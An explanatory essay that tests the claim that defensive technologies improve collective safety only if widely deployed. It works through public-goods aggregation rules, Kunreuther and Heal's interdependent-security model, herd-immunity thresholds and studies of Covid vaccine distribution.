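# Who a Defence Reaches: Distribution, Access and Collective Safety

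## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some people who fund protective technology propose, roughly, that a defence makes a society safer only if most of those at risk have it, and that a defence that stays with the rich or with governments may widen inequality instead. A medieval castle protected its lord, and whoever he let through the gate, from armed attackers. A town's clean water supply protects every household on the pipes from cholera. It also helps people who never drink it, because their neighbours no longer pass the disease on. The proposed rule bears on practical choices, such as how to price a vaccine or who should get an AI system that finds flaws in software. Whether the rule is true depends a good deal on what its terms mean.

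### The terms

A defensive technology is one whose main effect is to prevent or reduce harm to its users or to others. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), a commentary on the essay the rule comes from, shows that "main effect" is hard to define. A group that holds a vaccine can cause deaths elsewhere by withholding it, but nobody would call the vaccine a weapon, so a technology is not offensive just because its holders can use it to cause deaths. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whether a technology is defensive depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. The same AI system may favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, so "defensive" describes a technology in a particular use.

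Collective safety is the total expected harm across a population and how that harm is spread. A person's expected harm is the chance of suffering it multiplied by its size, and the total is the sum over everyone. Suppose 1,000 households each face a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 in a year. Each has an expected loss of 10, so the total is 10,000. If 100 households then buy a protection that cuts their expected loss to 1, while the other 900 stay at 10, the total falls to 9,100. But an unprotected household now has ten times the expected loss of a protected one. Because the total has improved while the spread has worsened, any assessment of whether the population is safer has to cover both.

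The offence–defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If a burglar needs £300 of tools to beat a £100 lock, the balance at that door is three to one in the defender's favour. The idea comes from military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann with an early formal treatment in 1998. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase more loosely to mean the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several more senses, including the extent of the damage and the incentive to attack. The cost definition best suits questions of distribution, because defenders differ in what they can afford.

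Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who applied the idea to computer security in 2019, found that when both sides spend more, the attacker tends to gain if overall spending is low and the defender if it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds the condition that defenders have to invest. Even if the balance favours defence and protection is cheap, an attacker who spends a little will beat a hospital that spends nothing.

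Coverage is the share of the people or systems at risk that actually have a given protection. It doesn't include those who only benefit from others having it, so an unvaccinated person whose neighbours are all vaccinated may be fairly safe but still counts as uncovered.

Openness, affordability and usability are supposed to raise coverage. A technology is open if anyone is free to inspect, copy, make and change it. It is affordable if those at risk can pay its full cost, including staff and upkeep. It is usable if people without special training can use it correctly. These properties often occur together, but each can exist alone. A laboratory may publish the complete recipe for a vaccine that only a costly plant with trained staff can make. That vaccine is open, but for a poor country it is neither affordable nor usable. A company may give away a security scanner whose code is secret and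 whose reports only a specialist can read. A household with a private alarm service only has to press a button, but it pays a high monthly fee for equipment it is not allowed to open.

### Where the claim comes from

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, published an essay called "My techno-optimism" in November 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued for more technology with few reservations. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted to choose which technologies to speed up, and called this position d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

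Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, observed that the essay had drawn praise both from people who wanted faster AI and from people who feared it. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First built a programme around the idea. Buterin's funds Balvi and Kanro have also supported the idea, giving more than $400 million for open-source biosecurity, pandemic prevention and cleaner indoor air, according to Kevin Owocki's *d/acc Market Map* (2026).

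Buterin's *d/acc* (January 2025) restates the programme, which calls for technologies that shift the offence–defence balance toward defence without giving central authorities more power. He thinks these two aims support each other. In his view, loose and democratic political orders can survive where defence is easy, but where it is hard, a period of general war is likely, followed by rule by the strongest. His model is the defence of Switzerland, or of Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia whose peoples long lived largely outside any state, as opposed to "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism".

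Buterin states the contrast in one sentence and does not explain it, but the definitions above help. Mountains and castle walls both make attack harder, so they are similar in their effect on the offence–defence balance. They differ in who controls the protection. Mountains shelter everyone in the valley and no one can take them away, whereas a lord can close the castle gate and ask for labour and obedience in return for opening it.

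The 2025 essay also considers the consequences of adopting only part of the programme. Decentralization without concern for defence leads to a world where attack is easy, with a constant risk of catastrophe or of a strongman who offers protection and never leaves. Slowing technology down forgoes its benefits and rewards whoever cheats. Defence without decentralization is the case closest to the castle, and Buterin worries that the centre may itself be the source of danger. His main example is Covid, where he cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne and the political backlash against vaccine mandates.

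Buterin illustrates success with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the new virus in the air. Instructions for a vaccine are free to all and call only for equipment that any modern medical facility already has. Most people do nothing, because filters and ventilation protect them. When the testers beep, about 60 per cent of people put on a mask, and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one. The 60 per cent figure is invented, but the story contains all three properties, and in it wide coverage brings the outbreak under control.

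Critics have mostly attacked other parts of d/acc. The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies will not be enough and governments must also slow the dangerous ones. Buterin partly conceded the point. He proposed legal liability for harm from AI and, if stronger measures proved necessary, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* goes further. It accepts that cryptography is a defence everyone can have, but doubts that every future weapon will have such a defence, and a single cheap, catastrophic weapon without one would be enough to defeat the strategy. Nielsen similarly fears what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies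 that are easy to make and that no one could govern once the knowledge was out.

Two of Nielsen's other doubts concern distribution directly. The first is that although anyone can in principle modify an open-source web browser, very few people have the skill, and fewer still have the time and money, so everyone else takes what the toolmakers give them. The second is that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because its makers capture so little of its value. According to Nielsen, the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the vaccines' value. D/acc includes no account of how to change this, and Nielsen could not see how d/acc related to inequality of wealth.

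Gitcoin, an organisation that raises and distributes money for open-source software and other public goods, works on this problem of payment. In April 2026 it published Owocki's *d/acc Ecosystem* (2026), which proposes five tests for deciding which defensive projects deserve funding. Four of the tests are how serious the threat is, whether the technology helps defenders more than attackers, whether it removes single points of failure, and whether it has already shown results. The other, listed third, is "accessibility and distribution". Owocki writes that defence-dominant technologies "only work if widely deployed", and warns that one which only the rich or governments can get may add to "inequality rather than collective safety". Owocki therefore wants evaluators to ask whether the technology is open-source, affordable and usable by non-experts.

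Buterin objects to the castle largely because of the lord's power and what he may do with it, whereas Owocki argues that the castle fails to defend the public. Owocki argues only briefly for this, saying that one person who uses encryption is only slightly safer, but everyone using it changes the whole security landscape. This reasoning has a gap, because elsewhere in the article he describes defence-dominant technologies as those whose widespread deployment makes everyone safer. Under that description wide deployment is sufficient, but under the criterion it is necessary. Water purification could meet the description and fail the criterion, since it protects a whole town when everyone has it and still prevents a lot of cholera when half the town does.

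Owocki gives no data for the criterion and does not apply it to a case. Owocki's *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026), which Gitcoin published the same day, sets out a different scheme, with checks on whether the product works, would really serve defence, and can cover its costs. None of these checks covers access, although Owocki does ask there whether decentralized platforms can win enough users. The criterion is best read as a funder's rule of thumb that is plausible but still needs testing.

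### Three statements in one

Owocki's few lines run together three statements, which need separate evidence. For any given defence, they are:

1. The coverage statement: the defence improves collective safety only if widely deployed.
2. The inequality statement: the defence may increase inequality if only a few hold it.
3. The access statement: openness, affordability and usability produce wide deployment.

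The coverage statement is the most strongly worded, because "only if" allows no exceptions. For a given defence, one clear case in which narrow deployment made the population safer would refute it. "Improves" has to mean that total expected harm falls, so that the statement stays separate from the inequality statement, which covers how harm is spread. The coverage statement also needs a figure for "widely", which Owocki does not give.

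The inequality statement has the opposite weakness, because "may" is so cautious that hardly any evidence could count against it. It becomes informative only when someone specifies how the inequality arises and what kind it is. Owocki does not say whether the gap is in safety, wealth or power. The worry is common. Buterin's *I support it only if it's open source* (2025) starts from the fear that only the rich will get life-extending treatments. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI tools, warns that restricting such tools to large organisations or governments may create an imbalance of power by excluding smaller organisations.

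Owocki implies the access statement but never quite asserts it. Owocki asks whether a defence is open, cheap and simple, and there would be little reason to ask this unless those qualities helped it to spread. Defences that have all three qualities but go unused would count against the statement. Closed or expensive defences that reached nearly everyone, perhaps because a government paid for them or required them, would show that there are other ways to achieve the same coverage.

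Three small cases show that each statement can be true while the other two are false. The first is a block of flats with a street door that locks only when people pull it shut. One careless tenant leaves the whole building open, so the lock protects nobody until almost everyone uses it, and the coverage statement is true. (Economists call such a protection a weakest-link good.) The inequality statement is false, because the careful tenants are exactly as exposed as the careless ones. The access statement is also false, because people leave the door ajar even though anyone may examine the lock and shutting the door is free and easy enough for a child.

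Fire sprinklers in a divided city could have the opposite result. Suppose owners in a rich district fit them, but landlords elsewhere do not because they do not live in their buildings. The design is free to copy, the parts are cheap and fitting them takes no training, so the access statement is false. Fires become rarer in the rich district and no more common anywhere else. Total harm therefore falls at low coverage, as it did among the 1,000 households, so the coverage statement is also false. But the inequality statement is true, because the gap between the districts has grown.

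The last example is a storm siren that one household owns and the whole town can hear. Everyone takes shelter when it sounds, and the owner is no safer than anyone else, so the coverage and inequality statements are both false. This is close to what economists call a best-shot good, where the single greatest effort sets everyone's level of protection. If every street soon has a siren because the plans are free, the parts are cheap and it works at the push of a button, the access statement is true, although the extra sirens make nobody safer.

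## How separate protections add up to collective safety

The street door of a block of flats protects the residents only if every tenant shuts it, while one household's siren is enough to warn a whole town. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a general account of this difference in 1983. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good (something everyone in a group enjoys, whether or not they paid for it) was the sum of what each member supplied. Hirshleifer added the weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets the smallest amount that any member supplies, and the best-shot rule, under which everyone gets the largest.

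In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore illustrate the three rules with a medieval city. If an army besieges the city and each family guards one stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. If single combat settles the war, it depends on the best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on the sum of all the citizens' efforts.

### Where the next unit of protection should go

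Suppose four sites have a protection level of 0.9 and a fifth has a level of 0.2, where the level is the chance that a site's defences stop an attack. The budget covers one upgrade, which can raise a strong site to 0.99 or the weak site to 0.6. The table shows the group's protection under each rule, with the sum divided by five to keep it between 0 and 1.

| | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
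| Before any upgrade | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| One strong site raised to 0.99 | 0.778 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Weak site raised to 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Average protection is a suitable measure for five separate shops, each with its own burglars. If burglars try every shop once a year and a successful burglary costs 100, expected losses total 120 a year, including 80 at the weak shop. Upgrading a strong shop cuts the total to 111, while upgrading the weak shop cuts it to 80. Upgrading the weak shop saves more only because the same money buys 0.4 of extra protection there and 0.09 at a strong shop. Each hundredth of protection is worth the same at any shop, so under this rule the money should go wherever it buys the most protection.

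If the five sites are stretches of one city wall, everyone inside is only as protected as the weakest stretch allows. Raising that stretch to 0.9 triples their protection, while strengthening any other stretch first adds nothing. After that, the builders have to raise all five together to improve protection further.

The maximum applies if a city has five walls, one inside another, and any army that can climb the highest can climb them all. Strengthening the lowest wall then makes the city no safer. Raising the chance that one of the best walls holds to 0.99 cuts the chance of a breach from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the city could then pull down the other four walls without becoming less safe.

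These figures do not account for an attacker who plans. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) analyses a contest in which an attacker and a defender divide their budgets among several sites and the defender has to hold every one. The defender does as well as if there were a single site and the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of sites. With equal budgets, a defender of one site succeeds half the time and a defender of five succeeds one time in ten. For even chances, the defender of five sites must spend five times as much as the attacker.

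### Who shirks

The five sites may have five owners, none of whom can move money to where it would do the most good. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models people who each decide alone how much effort to make. Person *i* gains *v* if the system works and loses *c* for each unit of effort *x*, and *v* and *c* can differ between people. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. The chance that the system works, P(F), rises with F, but by less and less. Each person's expected payoff is therefore P(F)*v* − *cx*.

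When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, each person wants the total to grow until another unit of effort would cost them more than it is worth to them. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the largest total. Once that person supplies it, the others have more than they would have provided themselves, so they add nothing. The total is still too small, because the one contributor ignores what the rest would gain from more. The work may also fall to the wrong person, since someone who could do it at lower cost but cares less about safety will leave it to someone who cares more. Varian gets the same result when safety depends on the largest single effort.

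When safety depends on the lowest effort, no one gains by free riding, because anyone who slackens lowers their own protection too. People match the lowest effort around them, and any common level can last, from zero up to the most that the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost would choose. If the five stretches of wall had five owners, the four good builders would notice that they were getting only 0.2 and would cut back to 0.2 themselves. All five might stay there even if each would gladly build to 0.9, provided the others did.

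*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. However, participants moved in turn, which may have reduced free riding under the weakest-link rule. People who decide at the same time can't be sure that others will match their effort. Varian shows that when they move in turn under this rule, the group always reaches its best stable level, because the first mover knows that the next will match any reasonable effort.

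When protection depends on the member who makes the least effort, it is weaker and harder to sustain in a larger group. Varian notes that when members' costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds protection very expensive, and that person weakens the whole system. When protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, a larger group has an advantage because it is more likely to include someone who can provide protection cheaply. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, add a problem of trust. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of dropping out, the chance that everyone stays in is 95 per cent in a group of five but only 37 per cent in a group of a hundred. In their model, even a slight rumour of one defection can lead everyone to abandon shared protection and rely on private remedies such as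 backups.

### When a partner's risk becomes one's own

A careless partner often reduces the benefit of protecting yourself without eliminating it. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal modelled this milder case in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airline baggage as their main example. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag from Malta that nobody inspected when it passed through Frankfurt and London.

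Take two airlines, each of which would lose L if a bomb exploded on its plane. An airline that does not screen has a chance p of a loss from a bag it loaded itself. Screening costs c and removes that chance. If the other airline does not screen, its transferred bags add a chance q of a loss, which the receiving airline cannot prevent. A second bomb does no further damage because the first destroys the plane.

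When the partner screens, an airline that spends c on screening avoids an expected loss of pL, so screening is worthwhile if c is below pL. When the partner does not screen, the airline's expected cost is c + qL with screening and pL + (1−p)qL without it, so screening is worthwhile only if c is below p(1−q)L. The threshold is lower by a factor of 1−q because a transferred bomb would sometimes destroy the plane anyway, and in those cases the airline's own screening prevents no loss.

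With L = 1000, p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and c = 190, the expected costs are as follows.

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | A 190, B 190 | A 290, B 200 |
| A does not screen | A 200, B 290 | A 280, B 280 |

If B screens, A pays 190 if it screens and 200 if it doesn't, so it screens too. If B doesn't screen, A pays 290 if it screens and 280 if it doesn't, so it doesn't. The outcomes where both airlines screen and where neither does are therefore both stable, because neither airline gains by changing its decision alone (a Nash equilibrium). Both prefer the first, where each pays 190 instead of 280. But if neither is screening, neither wants to go first, because its own cost would rise by 10.

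A small subsidy can remove the obstacle through what economists call tipping. Suppose a government pays A 11 towards screening. A's cost falls to 179, below the threshold of 180, so A screens whatever B does. With A screening, B can either pay 190 to screen or face an expected loss of 200, so it screens without a subsidy. The two airlines' combined expected costs drop from 560 to 369, or 380 if the subsidy is counted. The government could then stop paying, because with B screening, A would rather pay the full 190 than face an expected loss of 200. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* makes the same point about fire sprinklers, which no one has an incentive to remove once everyone in a building has them.

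Subsidising one airline tips the other into screening only within a certain range of costs. If screening costs less than 180, both airlines screen without intervention. At a cost of 230, neither would screen even if the other did, although both would be better off if both screened. Subsidising A would then not persuade B to screen, so a government would have to pay both airlines or compel them. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an airline association could refuse bags from members that do not screen.

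The number of parties matters too. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, if ten airlines have the same costs and risks and none of them screens, subsidies have to get five to start screening before the other five follow on their own. In *Modeling interdependent risks*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) call the smallest group that can tip the rest the minimum critical coalition, and show that it is also the cheapest. A vaccine can create the opposite incentive, because people whose neighbours are all vaccinated have less to fear and so less reason to get vaccinated.

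This model counts against the coverage statement that a defence improves collective safety only if widely deployed. When neither airline screens, their combined expected harm, excluding the cost of screening, is 560. It falls to 300 if A alone screens and to zero if both do, so protecting one of the two achieves nearly half of the possible gain. But nobody has a reason to provide this partial coverage, because A would pay for the screening while B would receive a benefit of 80 without paying.

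### A dyke, an asteroid, a software library and a hospital network

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was a low island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest section. Even if 99 per cent of the coast has a high dyke, the island still floods. The coverage statement seems as true as it could be here, and "widely" has to mean everywhere.

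Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an owner can build a wall around their own land. He imagines a square island split down the middle between two owners. Each half has a coastline equal to two sides of the square, and a wall along the boundary adds one more. An owner who builds all three lengths stays dry even if the neighbour's half floods. This costs more than cooperating, because two owners acting separately build five lengths where a joint dyke needs four. But with the inner wall, protection at each site depends mostly on its own defences, as with the five shops, and partial coverage does some good.

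The coverage statement is false for an asteroid deflector, which is close to a pure best-shot good. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* argues that averting an impact that would end humanity takes "a single best effort", and that one country would have good reason to supply it alone. A working deflector would protect countries that have no space programme, yet it would fail every part of Owocki's access test because it is not cheap, a non-expert could not use it, and its owner might well keep the design secret.

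It is less clear whether anyone would build one. A review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* warns that leaders would rather leave the cost to other countries that could afford it. Relying on others can weaken protection even when several countries act. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) models two players whose independent measures protect them both if at least one works. Suppose each player would build a measure with a one-in-two chance of success if it expected no help, but settles for a one-in-three chance because it expects the other to act. The chance that at least one measure works is then five in nine, only slightly better than the one-in-two chance a single player would have provided alone.

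The same review adds that everyone benefits from a single provider only if the provider cannot exclude them, a condition that matters more for Owocki's worry. No country could save itself from an asteroid large enough to cause extinction without saving the rest of the world. But the operator of a satellite navigation system, the review's other example, could in principle scramble the signal for everyone except its friends. A defence that one party supplies and can withhold is much more like the lord's castle than the siren.

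A shared software library, which is ready-made code that many programs use, follows all three rules at different stages. Anderson and Moore point out that one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, so writing the code depends on the minimum effort, while testing may depend on everyone's combined effort. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. Repair is often a best-shot task, since one expert can write a correction that serves every program using the library. A tool for finding flaws could therefore protect millions of people even if only the library's maintainers had it. The corrected version still has to reach those people, so coverage matters again unless a vendor installs it for them.

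A hospital network can come close to the weakest-link rule. Kunreuther and Heal observe that an intruder who gets into one computer on a network can often take over the rest. Baggage poses less of this danger because a bomb explodes only once, whereas a virus can infect every machine it reaches. Suppose ten hospitals share a network and face the same L, p and q as the airlines. If none of the others has protection, a hospital gains from protecting itself only if the cost is below about 77, compared with 181 for one of ten airlines. At a cost of 190, nine hospitals would need subsidies before the tenth would protect itself voluntarily.

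A cheaper solution resembles Brooks's inner wall. If engineers divide the network so that an intrusion at one hospital cannot spread, q falls to zero and the threshold rises to 200. Each hospital then has reason to pay 190 for protection whatever the others do. Barriers inside the network can thus make protection worth buying when no realistic subsidy would.

### Systems that mix the rules

The coverage statement therefore holds for some goods, such as a dyke without inner walls. It fails for best-shot goods, where one provider can protect everyone. Strictly speaking, it also fails for goods whose total protection is the sum of individual contributions, as it did for the sprinklers in the divided city.

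Hardly any real systems follow one rule exactly. Varian himself says that many are mixtures, and Brooks finds that most of the standard weakest-link examples do not fit the rule when examined closely. Wartime convoys, for instance, did not always move at the speed of their slowest ship. They left stragglers behind, and the liner *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on her speed. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extremes and studies the "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between, where the lowest or highest contribution counts for more than the others but does not determine the outcome alone.

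Suppose an attacker tries each of the five sites once, the defences succeed or fail independently, and a single breach ruins everyone. The chance that all five hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 13 per cent. Raising a strong site to 0.99 increases it to 14 per cent, and raising the weak one to 0.6 increases it to 39 per cent. The weak site is still by far the better one to upgrade, although upgrading a strong one now helps a little. If instead the attacker has to get past all five defences, the chance of a breach is 8 in 100,000. Upgrading the weak defence halves that chance and upgrading a strong one divides it by ten, so upgrading a strong one is still better.

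Narrow coverage still achieves little where one breach ruins everyone. If five sites each have a 20 per cent chance of holding, and their owners raise it to 90 per cent one after another, the first four upgrades raise the chance of holding every site from almost nothing to 13 per cent, and the fifth raises it to 59 per cent. More than three-quarters of the benefit comes from the last upgrade. "Only if" is then literally false but a fair guide in practice.

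Collective safety is harder to judge when the protections within one system add up in different ways. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes organisations that defend themselves against a hacker who chooses among them. Each spends too much on its own defences, partly because these push the hacker towards another organisation. Meanwhile, they all spend too little on linking their warning signals, which would help the whole group. In a case like this, advice to increase protection or widen coverage is useful only if it specifies which protection.

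The rule can also change as defences improve. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of two computers exchanging messages. While either machine is insecure, an attacker will target the weaker one, so the money should go there. Once both are secure, the attacker may turn to the routes between them, but has to cut every route to stop the messages, so one well-defended route is enough.

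## How much coverage is enough, and what counts as coverage

Owocki gives no figure for "widely", but epidemiologists can calculate one for vaccines against contagious diseases. A vaccine protects each person who receives it, but once enough people are immune, outbreaks die out and unvaccinated people are safe too.

### The herd immunity threshold

The calculation starts from the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. Suppose R0 is 3. If a share *i* of the population becomes immune and everyone mixes at random, a patient meets as many people as before, but only 1 − *i* of them can catch the disease. The patient therefore infects 3(1 − *i*) people on average. When this number is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the one before and the outbreak dies out. For any R0, the condition is R0(1 − *i*) < 1, which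 rearranges to

*i* > 1 − 1/R0.

The herd immunity threshold is two-thirds for an R0 of 3, and it rises with R0. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* puts it at 75 per cent for an R0 of 4, 80 per cent for 5 and 90 per cent for 10. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* explains that when a population is above the threshold, the reproduction number stays below 1 without anyone having to cut down on contacts.

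No vaccine works for everyone. If a vaccine makes a share E of its recipients immune, vaccinating a share V of the population makes a share VE immune, so V has to exceed (1 − 1/R0)/E. With an R0 of 3 and an E of 0.9, the coverage needed is about 74 per cent. For measles, *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* gives a required coverage, with two doses that are 95 per cent effective, of 88 per cent for an R0 of 6 and nearly 100 per cent for an R0 of 19. If R0 is 5 and E is 0.7, the formula gives 114 per cent, so the vaccine cannot stop outbreaks even if everyone takes it.

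Coverage below the threshold still prevents a lot of illness. The table shows the results for an R0 of 3 in the standard epidemic model, where people mix at random and cannot catch the disease twice.

| Immune before the outbreak | Share of the whole population that falls ill | Share of the non-immune that falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 94% |
| 20% | 70% | 88% |
| 40% | 44% | 73% |
| 60% | 13% | 31% |
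| 67% or more | close to 0% | close to 0% |

The coverage statement is therefore false for a vaccine like this, because immunity in a fifth of the population already reduces total harm by a quarter. Wide coverage is still more efficient, because raising it from 40 to 60 per cent prevents more illness than raising it from zero to 20 per cent. Much of the extra benefit goes to people without immunity.

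An early experiment with mice showed the same indirect benefit. *Global control of COVID-19* reports that when Topley and Wilson infected cages of mice in 1923, 97 per cent died in cages without immunised animals, compared with 33 per cent in immunised cages. In cages where a third of the mice were vaccinated, the death rate was 57 per cent, compared with the roughly 76 per cent expected from individual protection alone.

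### When the average hides a gap

The formula assumes that people mix at random. Suppose R0 is 3, 80 per cent of a population is immune, and the other fifth has no immunity. With random mixing, a patient infects 0.6 people on average and the outbreak soon ends. But if the unprotected fifth forms a community whose members have 80 per cent of their contacts with one another, a patient there infects 2.4 others on average. The outbreak reaches about 88 per cent of the community, or nearly 18 per cent of the whole population, even though overall immunity is well above the threshold. In this example, the disease can spread within the community if members have more than a third of their contacts with one another.

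World averages can mislead in the same way. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly half of the world's people had received two doses of a Covid vaccine by the end of 2021. Coverage was about 75 per cent in high-income countries but less than 2 per cent in many low-income ones. Most people's contacts are within their own country, so 75 per cent coverage in a distant country gives little protection to a country with 2 per cent.

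### Buterin's pandemic of 2042

The same arithmetic can test the imagined pandemic in Buterin's *d/acc*, which ends once 60 per cent of people follow the rule about masks and staying at home. If their compliance removes 60 per cent of transmission, the reproduction number falls to 40 per cent of its earlier value, so it must start below 2.5 to end below 1. Buterin credits "passive heavy air filtering" with a large reduction but gives no reproduction number. If the number would be 5 without the filters, they have to halve it, and if it would be 10, they have to cut it by three-quarters.

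Sixty per cent compliance may also remove less than 60 per cent of transmission, because masks leak and people who stay at home can infect their families. If following the rule cuts a person's spread by two-thirds, 60 per cent compliance removes only 40 per cent of transmission, and the filters have to bring the reproduction number below 1.67. Compliance also depends on who owns a tester, since people put on their masks when it beeps. If three-quarters of the population have one, 80 per cent of the owners must follow the rule to reach 60 per cent overall.

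The story depends at least as much on the coverage of filters as on the 60 per cent. In a district without filters, where R0 is 5, a patient still infects two others even if compliance removes the full 60 per cent of transmission. Filters have an advantage over masks because the people in a room don't have to do anything. They also keep working after the outbreak, whereas people would have to put their masks back on if the virus returned.

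### From available to effective

A tester left in a drawer counts towards coverage but protects nobody. Effective coverage is the share of people at risk who have a protection, use it correctly and are protected by it. For a vaccine, this is coverage multiplied by effectiveness, the product VE in the threshold formula.

In 1978 T. Tanahashi described, in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, how a health service loses people on the way to effective coverage. *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* lists the five stages as the people for whom the service is available, those who can reach it, those willing to use it, those who use it, and those who receive effective care.

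Suppose clinics stock enough vaccine for 90 per cent of a population. Of these people, 80 per cent can get to a clinic, 70 per cent of those who can get there are willing to be vaccinated, and 60 per cent of the willing turn up. The share of the population vaccinated is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30 per cent. If the vaccine works for 90 per cent of them, effective coverage, the share of the population actually protected, is about 27 per cent. A health ministry could still truthfully announce that the vaccine was available to 90 per cent of the population.

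Extra effort would help more at some stages of the chain than at others. Stocking enough for everyone would raise effective coverage from 27 to 30 per cent, while getting 90 per cent of the willing to turn up would raise it to 41 per cent. To reach the two-thirds needed for an R0 of 3, each of the five stages would have to keep about 92 per cent of the people who reached it.

Sheff, Bawah and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating health service coverage in Ghana's Volta Region*, measured a version of the chain with surveys in seven districts. Among children aged 12 to 23 months whose vaccination cards the interviewers saw, 94 per cent had received the tuberculosis vaccine given at birth, 91 per cent had all three doses against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 77 per cent had every basic vaccine in the national programme. Almost a fifth of the children who started therefore did not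 finish, and a figure based on first contact would have counted them as covered. The true gap may be wider, because parents who keep the card are probably more likely to complete the course.

The earlier stages in Ghana looked much worse than the results. Only 52 per cent of clinics had both vitamin A and a vaccine refrigerator, which Sheff and colleagues used as a sign of adequate supplies, and 81 per cent of mothers lived within four kilometres of a clinic or community health post. Multiplying these figures gives 42 per cent, less than half the share of children who got their first vaccine. But multiplying them is valid only if each percentage refers to the people who passed the previous stage. The surveys instead measured supplies across clinics and distance across households, and families may have used better-stocked clinics or seen a visiting nurse.

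### Covid vaccines and the countries that went without

The largest recent case of narrow distribution is the first year of Covid vaccination. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a transmission model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then ran it again without vaccines. Using excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year), they estimated that without vaccines, 31.4 million people would have died of Covid between December 2020 and December 2021, and that vaccination prevented 19.8 million of these deaths.

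Vaccination saved these lives with very uneven coverage. By the end of the period, 38 per cent of people in the modelled countries were fully vaccinated, with 69 per cent in high-income countries and under 4 per cent in low-income ones. Watson and colleagues attribute 79 per cent of the lives saved to direct protection of the vaccinated. They assumed that countries vaccinated people at high risk first, then worked down from the oldest to the youngest. A modest number of doses can prevent many deaths when they go to those most likely to die. This is strong evidence against the coverage statement, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the run without vaccines kept contact between people at the level of the real pandemic. Governments facing millions more deaths would probably have tightened restrictions.

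The uneven distribution still led to preventable deaths. The international vaccine scheme COVAX aimed to cover 20 per cent of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization set a target of 40 per cent for every country. In the model, meeting the COVAX target would have prevented another 156,900 deaths, and meeting the WHO target another 599,300. These figures are small next to the estimated 19.8 million deaths that vaccines prevented worldwide. In low-income countries, however, meeting the COVAX target would have increased the number of deaths prevented by 45 per cent, and meeting the WHO target would have increased it by 111 per cent.

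Both targets would have required extra doses in the countries that fell short. Moore and colleagues used an age-structured model of 152 countries to estimate the effect of sharing the existing supply. In the fullest version of sharing, each country could protect an equal proportion of its people from the start. This would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, a fall of about 13 per cent. Deaths would have fallen by 39 per cent in low-income countries but risen by 22 per cent in high-income ones. Sharing that began only after rich countries had offered two doses to everyone over 40 would have achieved much less, because many poorer countries had already had large waves of infection.

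Moore and colleagues conclude that distribution according to need benefits everyone. Their results support this for rich countries only if those countries keep other controls, such as limits on gatherings, for longer. With longer controls and full sharing, the modelled global death rate fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000. Much of this improvement came from an assumption about new variants. The model linked the virus's ability to spread to the number of people infected so far, and the Delta variant never appeared if infections stayed below about 35 per cent of the world's population. Fewer infections do give a virus fewer chances to mutate, but nobody can know whether they would have prevented Delta.

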